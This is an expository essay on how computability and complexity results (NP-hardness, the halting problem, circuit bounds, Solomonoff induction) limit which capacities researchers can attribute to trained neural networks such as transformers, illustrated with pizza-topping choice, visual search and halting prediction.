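# Uncomputable and intractable capacities: how complexity theory limits what a trained model can be said to compute

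## Capacities, algorithms and the cost of computing

Computability theory studies which problems a program can solve at all, and complexity theory studies how much time and memory the solvable ones need. Both apply to trained neural networks, because a network turns inputs into outputs by a definite procedure. Interpretability researchers, who study how networks produce their outputs, often explain a model's behaviour by crediting it with an ability, such as inferring, planning, keeping track of a changing situation, or predicting as well as its data allow. An ability defined precisely is a mathematical function, so theorems about that function apply to the model. Some of these functions are impossible for any program to compute. Others would, as far as anyone knows, take longer to compute than any computer will run. Still others can't be computed by a particular network design, even though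 an ordinary laptop can compute them easily.

### Behaviour and capacity

An image classifier can reliably separate photographs of cats and dogs from photographs of inanimate objects without having formed an abstract representation of animals. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) use this example in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* to warn against inferring such a representation from the sorting alone. If the animals in the training photographs mostly sit on grass and carpets, for example, the network could sort the photographs by their backgrounds. It would then score about as well on photographs from the same collection as a network that represents animals, and only unusual photographs, such as one of a dog on a car bonnet, would distinguish the two. Vilas and colleagues describe a regular pattern in the field in which researchers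 claim that a model has an interesting ability, and more rigorous experiments later find behaviour that counts against the claim.

A model's behaviour is what it does on the inputs someone has tried. A capacity is a systematic ability, specified by a set of inputs and the correct output for each. An attribution is the claim that a model has a particular capacity, and its domain is the set of inputs the claim covers. Test results alone cannot settle an attribution, because any finite list of inputs and outputs fits many functions that differ on untried inputs.

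Vilas and colleagues show what a specification looks like with factual recall, the ability that people have in mind when a language model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris". They define a fact as a triple (S, R, A) of a subject, a relation and an attribute, here France, capital and Paris. A fact domain D is a fixed set of such triples, for instance the facts of political geography. The capacity is then a computational problem:

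- Input: an incomplete triple (S, R, ⊥), where ⊥ marks the missing attribute and some complete triple (S, R, A) belongs to D.
- Output: a completion of the triple that belongs to D.

Even this small definition is more precise than the phrase "recalls facts". Switzerland has several official languages, and any of them is a correct answer under the definition. A prompt about the capital of Atlantis is outside the domain, so a model that invents a city in reply has not failed at factual recall as defined. A researcher who wants to include admitting ignorance needs a different definition, with more inputs and a new kind of output, and a model could have one capacity without the other.

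### Marr's levels

A definition of this kind leaves open how the system gets from input to output. Cognitive scientists usually separate what a system computes from how it does so by using a scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr. *Cognition and Intractability*, a textbook on complexity theory for cognitive scientists by van Rooij, Blokpoel and colleagues, starts from this scheme. At the computational level, a researcher states what function the system computes. At the algorithmic level, the researcher gives a step-by-step procedure for computing it, and at the implementation level, the researcher explains how the system's physical parts carry out those steps. Marr's example was a cash register. Its computational-level description is addition, F(a, b) = a + b. Its algorithm might work on decimal or binary digits, and either algorithm could run on gears, on a chip or in a brain.

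Many algorithms can compute the same function, because a function specifies only which output goes with which input. For factual recall, for example, a program could store D as a long table and look up the row for France and capital. Vilas and colleagues sketch a different procedure, based on earlier work on language models. It raises the scores of all attributes associated with the subject (Paris, but also the euro), all attributes associated with the relation (Paris, but also Rome and Tokyo), and all attributes associated with the pair. It then adds up the scores and returns the attribute with the highest total. The two procedures can agree on every input in D. They may differ on a subject outside D, where the table has no row but the scoring procedure still returns the attribute with the highest total.

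Vilas and colleagues add a level between algorithm and implementation for the elementary operations from which a network builds its algorithms. Their candidate for factual recall is a key-value memory, which is a pair of vectors. The key responds to a pattern in the input, such as a mention of France, and the value adds associated information to the output.

Most results in complexity theory concern the computational level. A proof that a function is hard to compute covers every algorithm for it, including those nobody has invented yet, so a researcher can use the proof before knowing anything about a network's internals. Finding that one algorithm is slow doesn't show that the function is hard, since a faster algorithm may exist.

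### Problems, instances and running time

In complexity theory, a problem is a general specification of inputs and required outputs, and an instance is one particular input. Van Rooij and colleagues illustrate this with a customer choosing pizza toppings. In the version they call Generalized Subset Choice, the input is a set of n toppings and a function that gives the value of every possible combination, and the output is a combination with the highest value. One customer choosing from one menu is an instance, and n is the input size.

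The obvious algorithm tries every combination. With 30 toppings there are 2^30 of them, over a billion, and at a hundred combinations a second the search takes about four months. With 40 toppings it takes three and a half centuries. Faster hardware shifts these figures without changing the pattern, as the times at a billion steps a second show:

| Input size n | n² steps | 2^n steps |
|---|---|---|
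| 10 | 0.1 microseconds | 1 microsecond |
| 30 | 0.9 microseconds | 1 second |
| 50 | 2.5 microseconds | 13 days |
| 100 | 10 microseconds | 4 × 10^13 years |

The last entry is nearly three thousand times the age of the universe. Each extra topping doubles the work, so a ten-million-fold gain in speed, from a hundred steps a second to a billion, allows the customer about 23 more toppings in the same four months.

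Computer scientists conventionally call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, such as n² or n³. This definition is generous, since an algorithm that needs n^100 steps is polynomial but too slow to be useful. Still, it sorts problems well in practice, and switching from one ordinary computer to another hardly ever changes a problem's classification.

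Running time here means worst-case time, the longest an algorithm takes on any instance of a given size. An algorithm with a terrible worst case can still do well on the instances that people care about. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* gives an example from the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest round trip through a list of places. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a tour of 24,978 places in Sweden. Proving that no shorter tour exists took researchers another fourteen months and the equivalent of about 85 years on a single processor. This instance now has an exact solution even though no one knows a polynomial-time algorithm for the general problem.

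The number of steps also depends heavily on the specification. If the value of a pizza is just the sum of the values of its toppings, the customer can go down the menu once and keep every topping with a positive value, which takes n steps. Van Rooij and colleagues point out that real choice doesn't work this way, because people who like pineapple and like olives may dislike them together. They therefore consider a middle version, Binary Subset Choice, in which each topping has a value, each pair of toppings has a bonus or penalty, and the value of a pizza is the total of both. All three versions are attempts to describe the same everyday ability, choosing the best combination, but the general version forces the customer to examine every subset, while the additive version is trivial. Working out how hard the version with pairs is requires more theory.

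### P, NP and problems beyond them

Theorists define the main complexity classes for problems with a yes-or-no answer. P contains the problems that some algorithm decides in polynomial time, even in the worst case. NP contains the problems in which every yes answer has a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) gives the example of a Sudoku puzzle, which may take a long time to solve, though a completed grid can be checked in seconds. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), a post on a blog by two complexity theorists, uses the example of a clique, a group of people who are all friends with one another. The problem is to decide from a social network's friendship records whether the network contains a clique of 300. A list of 300 names is a certificate,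 and checking it means looking up 44,850 pairs. Nobody knows a way to find such a list that is much faster than trying all the groups. A no answer is harder still to back up, because there is no obvious short proof that no such clique exists.

Every problem in P is also in NP, because an algorithm that finds the answer quickly needs no certificate. The P versus NP question is whether NP contains any other problems.

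Theorists compare problems by reduction, an efficient translation of the instances of one problem into instances of another. The clique problem translates into the choice of toppings. Each member of the network becomes a topping with value 1. Each pair of members who are not friends gets a penalty of 2, and each pair of friends gets neither bonus nor penalty. If a chosen set contains two people who are not friends, dropping one of them loses 1 in value but removes at least 2 in penalties, so the best set never contains such a pair. The best set is therefore a largest clique, and its value is the number of people in it. The translation is fast, taking one step for each pair of members, so a fast algorithm for Binary Subset Choice would also give a fast algorithm for cliques.

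This translation of cliques into toppings shows that choosing toppings is at least as hard as finding cliques. People often get the direction backwards, but translating toppings into cliques would show only that choosing toppings is no harder than finding cliques.

A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, which makes it at least as hard as all of them. An NP-hard problem that is itself in NP is NP-complete. The clique problem is NP-complete. *Computational Complexity* notes that tens of thousands of other problems are too, including map colouring with three colours and the yes-or-no form of the travelling salesman problem (is there a tour within a given distance?). A fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem would give fast algorithms for all of them. The translation above shows that Binary Subset Choice is NP-hard, so it has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP.

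P ≠ NP is a conjecture. Most computer scientists believe it, as Basu and Sabin report. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) put his confidence at 96% in November 2026, the day after Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of an algebraic counterpart of the conjecture. Neither proof settles whether P ≠ NP.

Reading "NP-hard" as "needs 2^n steps" relies on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. The hypothesis is that any algorithm for 3-SAT needs exponential time in the worst case. 3-SAT is the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula of a certain form. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, a Czech report of October 2026, OpenAI published an algorithm that is faster than exponential though still slower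 than polynomial, with a machine-checked proof, and the two researchers who first formulated the hypothesis were helping to organise an independent review. Aaronson already counts the hypothesis as refuted. If he is right, it can no longer support arguments that an NP-hard capacity must take exponential time. Arguments that such a capacity takes more than polynomial time are unaffected, because they assume only P ≠ NP.

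Cognitive scientists call a capacity intractable when the corresponding problem is computable but NP-hard or worse. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2020) applies the term to a classical account of rational action, in which an agent uses a representation of its situation to pick the action with the highest expected utility from a set of candidates. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time procedure does this for every situation.

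"Or worse" covers classes such as PSPACE, the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains all of NP, because a program can try one certificate after another and reuse the same memory each time. It also contains problems about strategy, such as whether the player to move can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size. A winning strategy has to answer every sequence of moves the opponent might make, so written out in full it can be exponentially long, which is too long for a short certificate. Theorists have shown that this problem is as hard as any in PSPACE. They believe that PSPACE is larger than NP, but they have not even proved that it is larger than P.

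All these problems are computable, meaning that a program can solve them given enough time. A function is uncomputable if no program halts with the right output on every input, however much time and memory it has. The standard example is deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever halt on a given input. Uncomputability does not depend on P ≠ NP or any other unproven conjecture. Only a function with infinitely many possible inputs can be uncomputable, because a program can store the answers for a finite list. Factual recall over a fixed set of facts is therefore computable whatever the facts are, and looking them up takes little computation once they are stored in a table.

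### The transformer and four questions about it

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each as a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention adds information from earlier positions to each vector, weighted by how well the vectors match, and a small feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately. Vilas and colleagues name both parts as possible locations of the key-value memories described above. The model uses the final vector at the last position to compute a probability for every possible next token. This whole process is called a forward pass. The number of layers doesn't depend on the input's length, so a longer input adds parallel work within each layer but no sequential layers. To produce text,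 the model adds a token to the input and runs again. In a chain of thought, it generates intermediate tokens, such as the working of a calculation, which become input to later passes and give it more sequential steps before it has to answer.

When a researcher attributes a capacity to a trained model, four questions are easy to confuse. Can any program compute the function? Can a program compute it in feasible time? Can the model's architecture compute it with some setting of the weights? Can training find such a setting with a feasible amount of data and time?

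If no program can compute a function, no transformer can either, because a transformer running on a computer is a program. Unless P = NP, a transformer also cannot solve an NP-hard problem on all inputs, whether in one forward pass or with a chain of thought of polynomial length. A forward pass takes a number of arithmetic operations polynomial in the input length, and the chain of thought repeats such passes a polynomial number of times, so both take polynomial time.

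A function can be easy to compute in general and still be too hard for a single forward pass. Given five different cups in a row and a long list of swaps, a short program can find the final order by going through the list once. Results on circuits of limited depth give good reason, though not proof, to think that a single forward pass cannot do this for lists of every length. The task is much easier for a model that writes down the order after each swap.

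Theorists call a function expressible if some setting of the weights computes it, and learnable if training finds such a setting. One example is the function that determines whether a string of a hundred bits has an odd number of ones at fifty secret positions. An engineer who knows the positions can build a small network that computes this function correctly for every string. Gradient descent trains a network by adjusting the weights step by step to reduce the error on examples. It can fail to learn this function even from very many examples, because the adjustments carry almost no information about which positions count.

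## How a limit on computation rules out an explanation

Suppose a researcher gives a language model pizza menus from Binary Subset Choice, the version with bonuses and penalties for pairs of toppings, and the model usually recommends the best combination. She explains this by writing that the model works out the best combination. She doesn't limit her explanation to the menus she tried, so taken literally, it means that the model solves Binary Subset Choice for every menu. Because that problem is NP-hard, she has reason to doubt her explanation even before she examines the model's weights.

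### The argument

Her doubt rests on an argument with this form:

1. According to the explanation, model M computes function F on domain D.
2. No procedure that stays within resources R computes F on all of D.
3. M stays within R.
4. So M does not compute F on all of D, and the explanation is false as stated.

In her case, F is Binary Subset Choice, D contains menus of every length, and R is polynomial time. Premise 2 holds unless P = NP. Premise 3 holds for a forward pass and for a polynomial-length chain of thought.

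Under the definition in van Rooij, Wright and Wareham's *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations* (2012), an algorithm computes a function only if it gives the right output for every input in the domain. A model that errs on even one menu therefore does not compute the function. The researcher's good test results are compatible with such an error, and she cannot use the argument to choose which menu to test next.

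Unless P = NP, any polynomial-time procedure for an NP-hard function must give wrong answers on infinitely many menus. Van Rooij and colleagues base this on an observation by the computer scientist Schöning. Suppose the procedure failed on only finitely many menus. A programmer could store those menus in a table with their right answers, and write a new procedure that checks the table first and runs the old procedure on everything else. Checking a fixed table adds a constant amount of time, so the new procedure would be right on every menu and still run in polynomial time, which would mean that P = NP. The menus on which the old procedure fails may still be rare, and all of them may be longer than any menu a restaurant has ever printed.

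### What the researcher can do about it

She has five possible responses:

- She can shrink D. A menu of 15 toppings has only 32,768 combinations, so a claim about menus up to that length is safe from the argument.
- She can weaken what counts as a correct output, for example by accepting any combination that comes close to the best. This helps only if the weaker task is easier, which she would have to show.
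- She can replace F. Perhaps the model solves the easy additive version, which ignores the pairs.
- She can credit the model with more resources, such as written steps or an external program.
- She can deny the hardness assumption behind premise 2.

Shrinking D or replacing F gives her a claim she can test. If the model ignores pairs, it will recommend pineapple with olives even when the menu gives that pair a heavy penalty. If it searches exhaustively on short menus, it should start to fail as menus grow.

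Whether extra resources help depends on the function. Written steps make it much easier to keep track of the five cups, but premises 2 and 3 still hold for the choice of toppings if the number of steps is polynomial. A model that passes the menu to an optimisation program may get exact answers on fairly long menus, but then the capacity belongs to the model and the program together, and the program would still take centuries on some menus.

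To save her explanation by denying the hardness assumption, the researcher would have to hold that P = NP and that a language model contains an algorithm that proves it. Still, P ≠ NP is a conjecture, and some hardness arguments rest on stronger conjectures, so she should say which one her argument uses.

### How cognitive scientists came to use it

The argument is older than language models. In 1989, the computer scientist Tsotsos applied it to vision in *The Complexity of Perceptual Search Tasks*. He studied how hard it is to decide whether a target appears in an image. He proved that the problem is NP-complete in the size of the image when the search is bottom-up, meaning that it cannot use knowledge of the target to predict which pixels belong to it. When the target does guide the search, the time grows only in proportion to the number of items on display. He concluded that theories of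 general vision could not rely on purely bottom-up processing. *A New Proof of the NP-Completeness of Visual Match* (Rensink, 1989) gives a cleaner proof of the same hardness result. Both proofs translate the Knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable items that fit under a weight limit, into a problem of matching images.

People routinely find things in scenes, and do it well. In *Analyzing vision at the complexity level* (1990), Tsotsos took this as evidence that the visual system solves a reshaped problem, made tractable by approximations and good use of the brain's resources. He kept premises 2 and 3 and replaced F.

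An objection followed within a year, and its title gives the gist: Kube (1991), in *Unbounded visual search is not both biologically plausible and NP-Complete*. The details are in a dissertation on complexity theory in psychology, van Rooij (2003), in *Tractable Cognition*. Formally, bottom-up matching gives each pixel a difference score and a correlation score. The question is whether some set of pixels has a total difference of at most θ and a total correlation above a given level. Kube's algorithm goes through the pixels one at a time and fills in a table. The entry BEST(i, j) is the highest correlation obtainable from the first i pixels with a total difference of at most j, and it follows from earlier entries:

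BEST(i, j) = max( BEST(i − 1, j), corr(i) + BEST(i − 1, j − diff(i)) )

The first option leaves pixel i out, and the second includes it if its difference score fits. The number of entries in the table is about the number of pixels times θ. With a million pixels and difference scores of at most 255, the table has roughly 2.5 × 10^14 entries, which is a lot but far fewer than the 2^1,000,000 sets of pixels that an exhaustive search would try. The running time becomes exponential only when θ is exponentially large compared with the size of the image, and scores that large don't arise for an eye that distinguishes a limited number of brightness levels.

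Tsotsos replied that fast algorithms of this kind have no counterpart in the brain and don't fit the time people take. He may be right, but he is then rejecting bottom-up theories because of facts about brains, not because of NP-hardness. Kube's objection amounts to shrinking D, and it works because the hardness proof depends on inputs that the system never receives. Anyone who uses premise 2 has to check whether their hardness proof also depends on such inputs.

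Such arguments rest on the Tractable Cognition thesis. *The Tractable Cognition Thesis* (van Rooij, 2008) holds that computational tractability constrains human cognitive capacities, so psychologists can set aside any theory that credits people with an intractable function. Applying the thesis requires a definition of tractable. Frixione (2001), one of the first to make the case explicitly, argued that cognitive functions are among those computable in polynomial time, and urged psychologists to use this to narrow their theories. Van Rooij named this version the P-Cognition thesis. She also relies on the Invariance thesis, a widely accepted claim in computer science that any two reasonable computing machines differ in running time by at most a polynomial factor. If the claim is true, a function that takes more than polynomial time on a laptop also takes more than polynomial time in a brain,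 whatever sort of machine a brain is.

The P-Cognition thesis may be too strict. Van Rooij (2008) warns that it could exclude true theories from investigation. She proposes a looser version based on fixed-parameter tractability, which allows running time to grow exponentially, but only with some parameter of the input that stays small in practice.

Psychologists have reacted to hardness results in different ways. Oaksford and Chater wanted to abandon logic as a model of everyday reasoning because checking whether a set of beliefs is consistent is NP-hard. Levesque faced the same difficulty and looked for a more limited logic. Thagard and Verbeurgt kept their NP-hard function and supposed that people compute it with heuristics. Van Rooij defends only Levesque's response. She argues that one hardness result is not enough to reject a whole framework, and that the Bayesian framework Oaksford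 and Chater preferred has intractability results of its own. She also objects to Thagard and Verbeurgt's proposal on the grounds that a heuristic for a function computes a different function.

### The same argument about a network

Vilas and colleagues apply this reasoning to neural networks. They warn that a researcher can clearly define a computational problem that no system could solve in practice because it is uncomputable or intractable. The problem may also be one that the model's architecture cannot express. In either case, the researcher's account is inconsistent between levels, because the computational-level description names a function that the implementation cannot compute. They propose that interpretability researchers test such descriptions formally, with the tools of theoretical computer science, as well as by experiment. They also list this kind of analysis among the field's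 gaps.

Premise 3 is much better supported for networks than for people. Nobody knows what kind of computer a brain is, and van Rooij has to answer critics who say that thought is parallel, or random, or not computation at all. Anyone who has a network's weights can count them and its layers, and can check its numerical precision and maximum input length. For a closed commercial model, the developer can do this.

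A transformer performs roughly two arithmetic operations per weight for each token, plus some for attention, which grow with the length of the text. A model with 10^12 weights that writes 100,000 tokens therefore performs a few times 10^17 operations. A menu of 60 toppings has 2^60 combinations, or about 1.2 × 10^18, so the model cannot have searched them exhaustively, even at one operation per combination. Running the operations in parallel makes no difference, because it reduces the time taken and not the number of operations needed. The model could still have used a cleverer algorithm that skips most of the combinations.

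Language models usually choose their tokens partly at random, but Van Rooij explains why random machines cannot rely on lucky guesses to get around NP-hardness. A textbook definition of NP uses a "non-deterministic" machine that guesses a certificate and then checks it. This machine counts as solving a problem if even one of its possible runs succeeds. A real random machine has to succeed with a reasonable probability, and if only one combination of 40 toppings is best, a blind guess finds it about once in a trillion tries.

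### Every finite function is a table

The main objection is that real models are finite. According to *Tractability and the computational mind*, complexity theory is defined in terms of limit behaviour, meaning what happens as inputs grow without end. A deployed model has a longest input, so it can receive only finitely many inputs, and a table can hold the right answer to each. Premise 2 is then false for this domain, unless R excludes the table. Schöning's table of exceptions leads to the same point, because a programmer can use it to correct any finite set of answers without changing whether a problem is NP-hard. NP-hardness alone therefore implies nothing about any finite set of inputs, including all those that fit in the model's context.

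The objection is logically correct. Van Rooij concedes a version of it, that intractability is not an issue where inputs are small in practice. But the objection shows only that a table exists in principle, and a table that explains the model's behaviour has to fit inside the model. Twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 words can form 50,000^20 inputs, or about 10^94. A model with 10^12 weights of 16 bits each stores 1.6 × 10^13 bits. Even at one bit per answer, the model could store answers for only about one input in 10^81.

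Most of those strings are gibberish, so a count of sensible inputs is more convincing. Suppose a menu has 40 toppings of equal value, and each pair either clashes or doesn't. With 780 pairs, there are 2^780 possible menus, or about 10^235. Even if menus that differ only in the order of their toppings are counted as one, at least 10^186 remain. Each is a valid instance of the problem and fits easily into a current model's context. A model that answered nearly all of them correctly could not be looking the answers up. It would have to use some regularity in the problem, and a regularity that yields answers with little computation is an algorithm, at least for menus of that size.

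There are 2^(10^94) ways to assign yes or no to the 10^94 possible twenty-token inputs, but at most 2^(1.6 × 10^13) settings of the weights. The model therefore cannot compute nearly all functions on these inputs, however it is trained. The proof relies on no unproven conjecture. However, it does not show that any particular function is out of reach, and the functions that researchers attribute to models are highly regular, unlike most functions.

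### Small circuits and good advice

Counting rules out the table, but it doesn't rule out a compact procedure for menus of 40 toppings, even though no efficient algorithm exists for menus in general.

Theorists study this possibility with circuits. A circuit is a fixed arrangement of simple gates (AND, OR, NOT) that accepts inputs of only one length. An ordinary algorithm is uniform, meaning one program handles every length, but a family of circuits may be non-uniform, with a separate design for each length and no single algorithm that produces them all. The class P/poly contains the problems that can be solved by a family of circuits whose number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. An equivalent definition uses a polynomial-time program that receives an extra string of polynomial length, called advice. The advice can depend on the length of the input but not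 on the input itself, and there need not be an algorithm that computes it.

P/poly contains uncomputable problems because it allows different advice for each input length. For example, if all computer programs are numbered, an input of n ones can stand for the question of whether program n ever halts. No program can decide this for every n, because that would solve the halting problem. But each input length has only one such question, so a single bit of advice is enough to answer it. A proof that a function is uncomputable therefore doesn't rule out a tiny circuit for any one input length.

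A trained transformer with a fixed context resembles such a circuit. Its weights work like advice, because training fixes them before the input arrives and they stay the same for every input. The researcher with the pizza menus can't dismiss this by citing P ≠ NP, which applies only to uniform algorithms.

Karp and Lipton proved in 1980 that if NP-complete problems had circuits of polynomial size, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level. The hierarchy sorts questions by how "there is" and "for every" alternate in them. An NP question uses only "there is", as in whether there is a clique of a given size in a network. One level up are questions such as whether the network would still contain a clique of that size whichever ten per cent of its members were removed, which has the form "for every removal there is a clique". Theorists believe that each further alternation adds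 difficulty.

To prove this, suppose small circuits could decide whether a clique exists. A slightly larger circuit could then find one by deleting members one at a time and keeping each deletion that leaves a clique in place. The question about removals then becomes equivalent to asking whether there is a small circuit that outputs a clique of the right size for every removal. A bad circuit cannot produce a false yes, because anyone can check the cliques it outputs. This changes the form of the question from "for every ... there is" to "there is ... for every". Repeating the step reduces all the higher levels to the second.

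So if the polynomial hierarchy does not collapse, no family of polynomial-size networks can compute an NP-hard capacity at all input lengths, even with ideal weights. But this theorem concerns how network size grows with input length, so one good circuit for menus of 40 toppings would not contradict it. Direct proofs do not rule out such a circuit in a large language model either. The lower bounds proved so far for general circuits on explicit problems in NP are only small multiples of the input length, far below the size of any such model.

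Training is also a much more limited source of advice than the definition of P/poly allows. If a company trains a larger model for each longer context, in time polynomial in the context length, on examples generated by a polynomial-time program, then training and answering together form one uniform randomised algorithm. That algorithm cannot solve an NP-hard problem at every length unless randomised polynomial-time algorithms can solve every problem in NP, which few theorists believe.

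Actual training has two advantages over this imaginary case. A large training run takes more than 10^25 operations, about 2^83, so it could include a search too long to run for any single answer, if the result were useful for many later inputs. The training data can also contain solutions that people or specialised programs found with great effort or a lot of computation. Anyone who appeals to either advantage needs to account for the effort or computation it requires. Rich and colleagues make the same point about human minds. They examine three proposals that make cognition tractable by letting evolution supply shortcuts or specialised modules, and argue that each one only moves the intractability to evolution.

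### How strong the conclusions are

The limits differ in what they assume and in what they exclude:

| Limit | Unproven assumption | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| F is uncomputable | None | Any program that is right on all of an infinite domain |
| F is NP-hard | P ≠ NP | A polynomial-time algorithm that is right at every input size |
| F is NP-hard, with separate weights for each size | The polynomial hierarchy does not collapse | A family of polynomial-size networks that is right at every size |
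| F is too deep for one forward pass, as with the cups | Certain shallow circuits are weaker than deeper ones | A fixed number of layers that is right at every length |
| The answers outnumber the bits in the weights | None | Storing the answers one by one |

Every row except the storage count concerns inputs of all sizes, so a researcher who applies one to a deployed model has to assume that the model's way of working would carry over to longer inputs if someone enlarged the context. A claim that a model has a capacity often already implies this. Someone who says that a model can add does not usually mean that it can add numbers of up to 40 digits by a method that is useless for 41. If the researcher does mean only the inputs that fit in the context, the asymptotic theorems do not refute her claim, and she needs a count or an experiment to test it.

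The same four rows are also about the worst case. They rule out a model that is right on every input in the domain, but they do not show how often a model fails. Van Rooij defends worst-case analysis by pointing out that it often agrees with average-case analysis. For example, finding one particular subset of n items by trying them all takes 2^n steps at worst and half as many on average, which is still exponential. But this example assumes exhaustive search, and a good algorithm can do much better on a real instance of an NP-hard problem, as the exact solution of the Swedish tour shows. Van Rooij accepts that the two analyses can diverge when some inputs are much likelier than others, and suggests leaving the very unlikely inputs out of the domain and analysing the rest. The pizza researcher would then describe the menus people actually write and ask whether the choice is still hard on those.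 Until she does, she can still claim that her model usually finds the best combination on ordinary menus, but she cannot claim that it does so on every menu unless P = NP.

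## Uncomputable capacities: the halting problem and ideal prediction

With enough time, a computer could find the best pizza on any menu, but some other problems can't be solved in any amount of time. Suppose a researcher gives a coding model a few hundred short programs, finds that it usually identifies the ones that run forever, and writes that the model can tell whether a program will halt. If she means all programs, her claim is false for this model and would be false for any other.

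### Why no program decides halting

The proof assumes that a perfect halting tester exists and then uses it to build a program that defeats it.

1. Suppose a program called HALTS takes the text of any program P and any input x. It always finishes, and it answers yes if P eventually stops on x and no if P runs for ever.
2. A programmer uses HALTS to write a second program, CONTRARY, which takes the text of a program P. CONTRARY calls HALTS to find out whether P stops when its input is its own text. If the answer is yes, CONTRARY enters an endless loop. If the answer is no, CONTRARY stops.
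3. The programmer runs CONTRARY on its own text. If HALTS answers yes, meaning that CONTRARY stops on this input, CONTRARY loops for ever. If HALTS answers no, CONTRARY stops at once.
4. HALTS is wrong in both cases, so no program can do what step 1 describes.

The proof does not depend on how HALTS works, so it covers a neural network running on a computer as well as hand-written code. It also extends to other abilities by reduction. If we add a crashing line to the end of a program that never crashes, the new program crashes exactly when the original halts. A model that could always tell whether code will crash could therefore decide halting.

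A model can still correctly predict whether many programs halt. Code without loops or recursion always halts, for example, and an empty infinite loop never does. Other programs are much harder to judge, even when they are short. A few lines of code can search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop on finding one. This program runs forever if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, so determining whether it halts would settle the conjecture. Any halting tester that always gives an answer must also be wrong about infinitely many programs. If it made only finitely many mistakes, adding a table of corrections would make it a perfect tester, which cannot exist.

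The question becomes computable with a time limit. A computer can find out whether P stops on x within T steps by running P for T steps. A limit of 10^18 steps takes only 19 digits to write down, but at a billion steps a second the run lasts about 32 years. No general shortcut exists, because if some program could always answer in far fewer than T steps, a version of CONTRARY could call it and still have time to do the opposite before the limit. The researcher can therefore claim that her model recognises halting for a stated kind of program, or within a stated number of steps, and test that claim.

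### Prediction with every program at once

Developers train language models to predict the next token, and some researchers have suggested that the best possible predictor describes well what the trained models do. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed this predictor in 1964. It considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives short programs more weight.

To define it, fix a universal machine U, which can run any program written as a string of bits. A program p with a length of ℓ(p) bits gets the weight 2^(−ℓ(p)), which is the chance of producing p by flipping a coin for each bit. The probability that a sequence begins with the string x is then

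M(x) = the sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) over all programs p whose output begins with x,

where each program counts only up to the last bit that U reads in order to print x. After seeing x, the predictor gives the next symbol a the probability M(xa) / M(x).

A toy version with three programs shows how this works:

| Program | Length | Weight | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 bits | 8/32 | 000000000000… |
| B | 3 bits | 4/32 | 010101010101… |
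| C | 5 bits | 1/32 | 010001000100… |

Suppose the first observed bit is 0. All three programs fit, with a total weight of 13/32. B and C print 1 next, so the probability of a 1 is 5/13, or about 38%. If the second bit is 1, A no longer fits. B and C both print 0 as the third bit. After 010, B prints 1 and C prints 0, so the probability of a 1 is 4/5. A fourth bit of 0 would leave only C.

If a computable source generates the data, the full predictor's total expected squared error over an endless sequence is at most K × ln 2, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the source. For a source whose shortest program is 1,000 bits long, the total is at most about 693.

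These probabilities are hard to compute when a program stops printing. Suppose the toy example also includes a two-bit program D, which prints 010 and then computes for a very long time without printing anything more. If D eventually prints 0, its weight of 8/32 counts towards 0, and the probability of a 1 falls from 80% to 4/13, or about 31%. If D never prints again, 80% is correct. Choosing between these figures requires determining whether D will ever print another bit, which is a version of the halting problem.

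No program can compute Solomonoff's predictions, though D shows only that the obvious procedure gets stuck. Suppose some program did compute them. Another program, like CONTRARY, could then repeatedly compute the next prediction and print whichever bit is less likely. The predictor would give each printed bit a probability of at most one half, so its squared error would grow by at least one half at each step, without limit. But the sequence comes from a program, so the guarantee caps the total error, which is a contradiction. For any computable predictor, including a neural network, the same method gives a program that generates a sequence the predictor mispredicts for ever.

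### What the hypothesis about transformers claims

In *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction*, Young and Witbrock (2024) hypothesize that Solomonoff's predictor is a good model of transformers and that transformers come closer to it than any other prediction method does. They also offer separate hypotheses about the trained model in use and about training by gradient descent. They accept that no transformer can match the predictor exactly.

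Young and Witbrock argue that neural networks can emulate any program in principle. They also draw on the "lottery ticket" hypothesis, that a large random network contains small subnetworks that can learn a task about as well by themselves. They suggest that training finds and strengthens the useful subnetworks, much as Solomonoff's predictor shifts its weight to programs that fit the data. Neither argument shows that a network weights programs by their length, the defining feature of Solomonoff's predictor.

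Young and Witbrock also discuss evidence against the idea. Delétang and colleagues found that transformers generalise well on tasks that need only a fixed number of memory states, but worse on tasks that need more elaborate memory. Young and Witbrock therefore add more modest hypotheses. A transformer might be a Solomonoff predictor with limited memory, or a mixture of simpler devices such as finite-state automata, or training might settle on simple kinds of computation first.

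Young and Witbrock quote Solomonoff's own view that nearly all methods of induction approximate his. If he was right, calling a transformer an approximation of Solomonoff induction does not distinguish it from a forecaster who always repeats the last value. The claim becomes informative once a researcher states how close the model comes, on which sequences and by what measure.

### Training networks on random programs

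Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, tried to bring networks closer to the ideal. They replaced M with a computable version that includes only programs of up to L bits, stops each program after s steps, and ignores output beyond n symbols. A computer could calculate this version exactly by running every program, but the number of programs grows exponentially with L. Sampling from it takes much less computation, because each sample only requires generating a random program, running it within the limits and recording its output. A network that fitted such samples perfectly would reproduce the bounded version of M. This result assumes that the network has enough capacity and that training finds the right weights, assumptions that Grau-Moya and colleagues call unrealistic.

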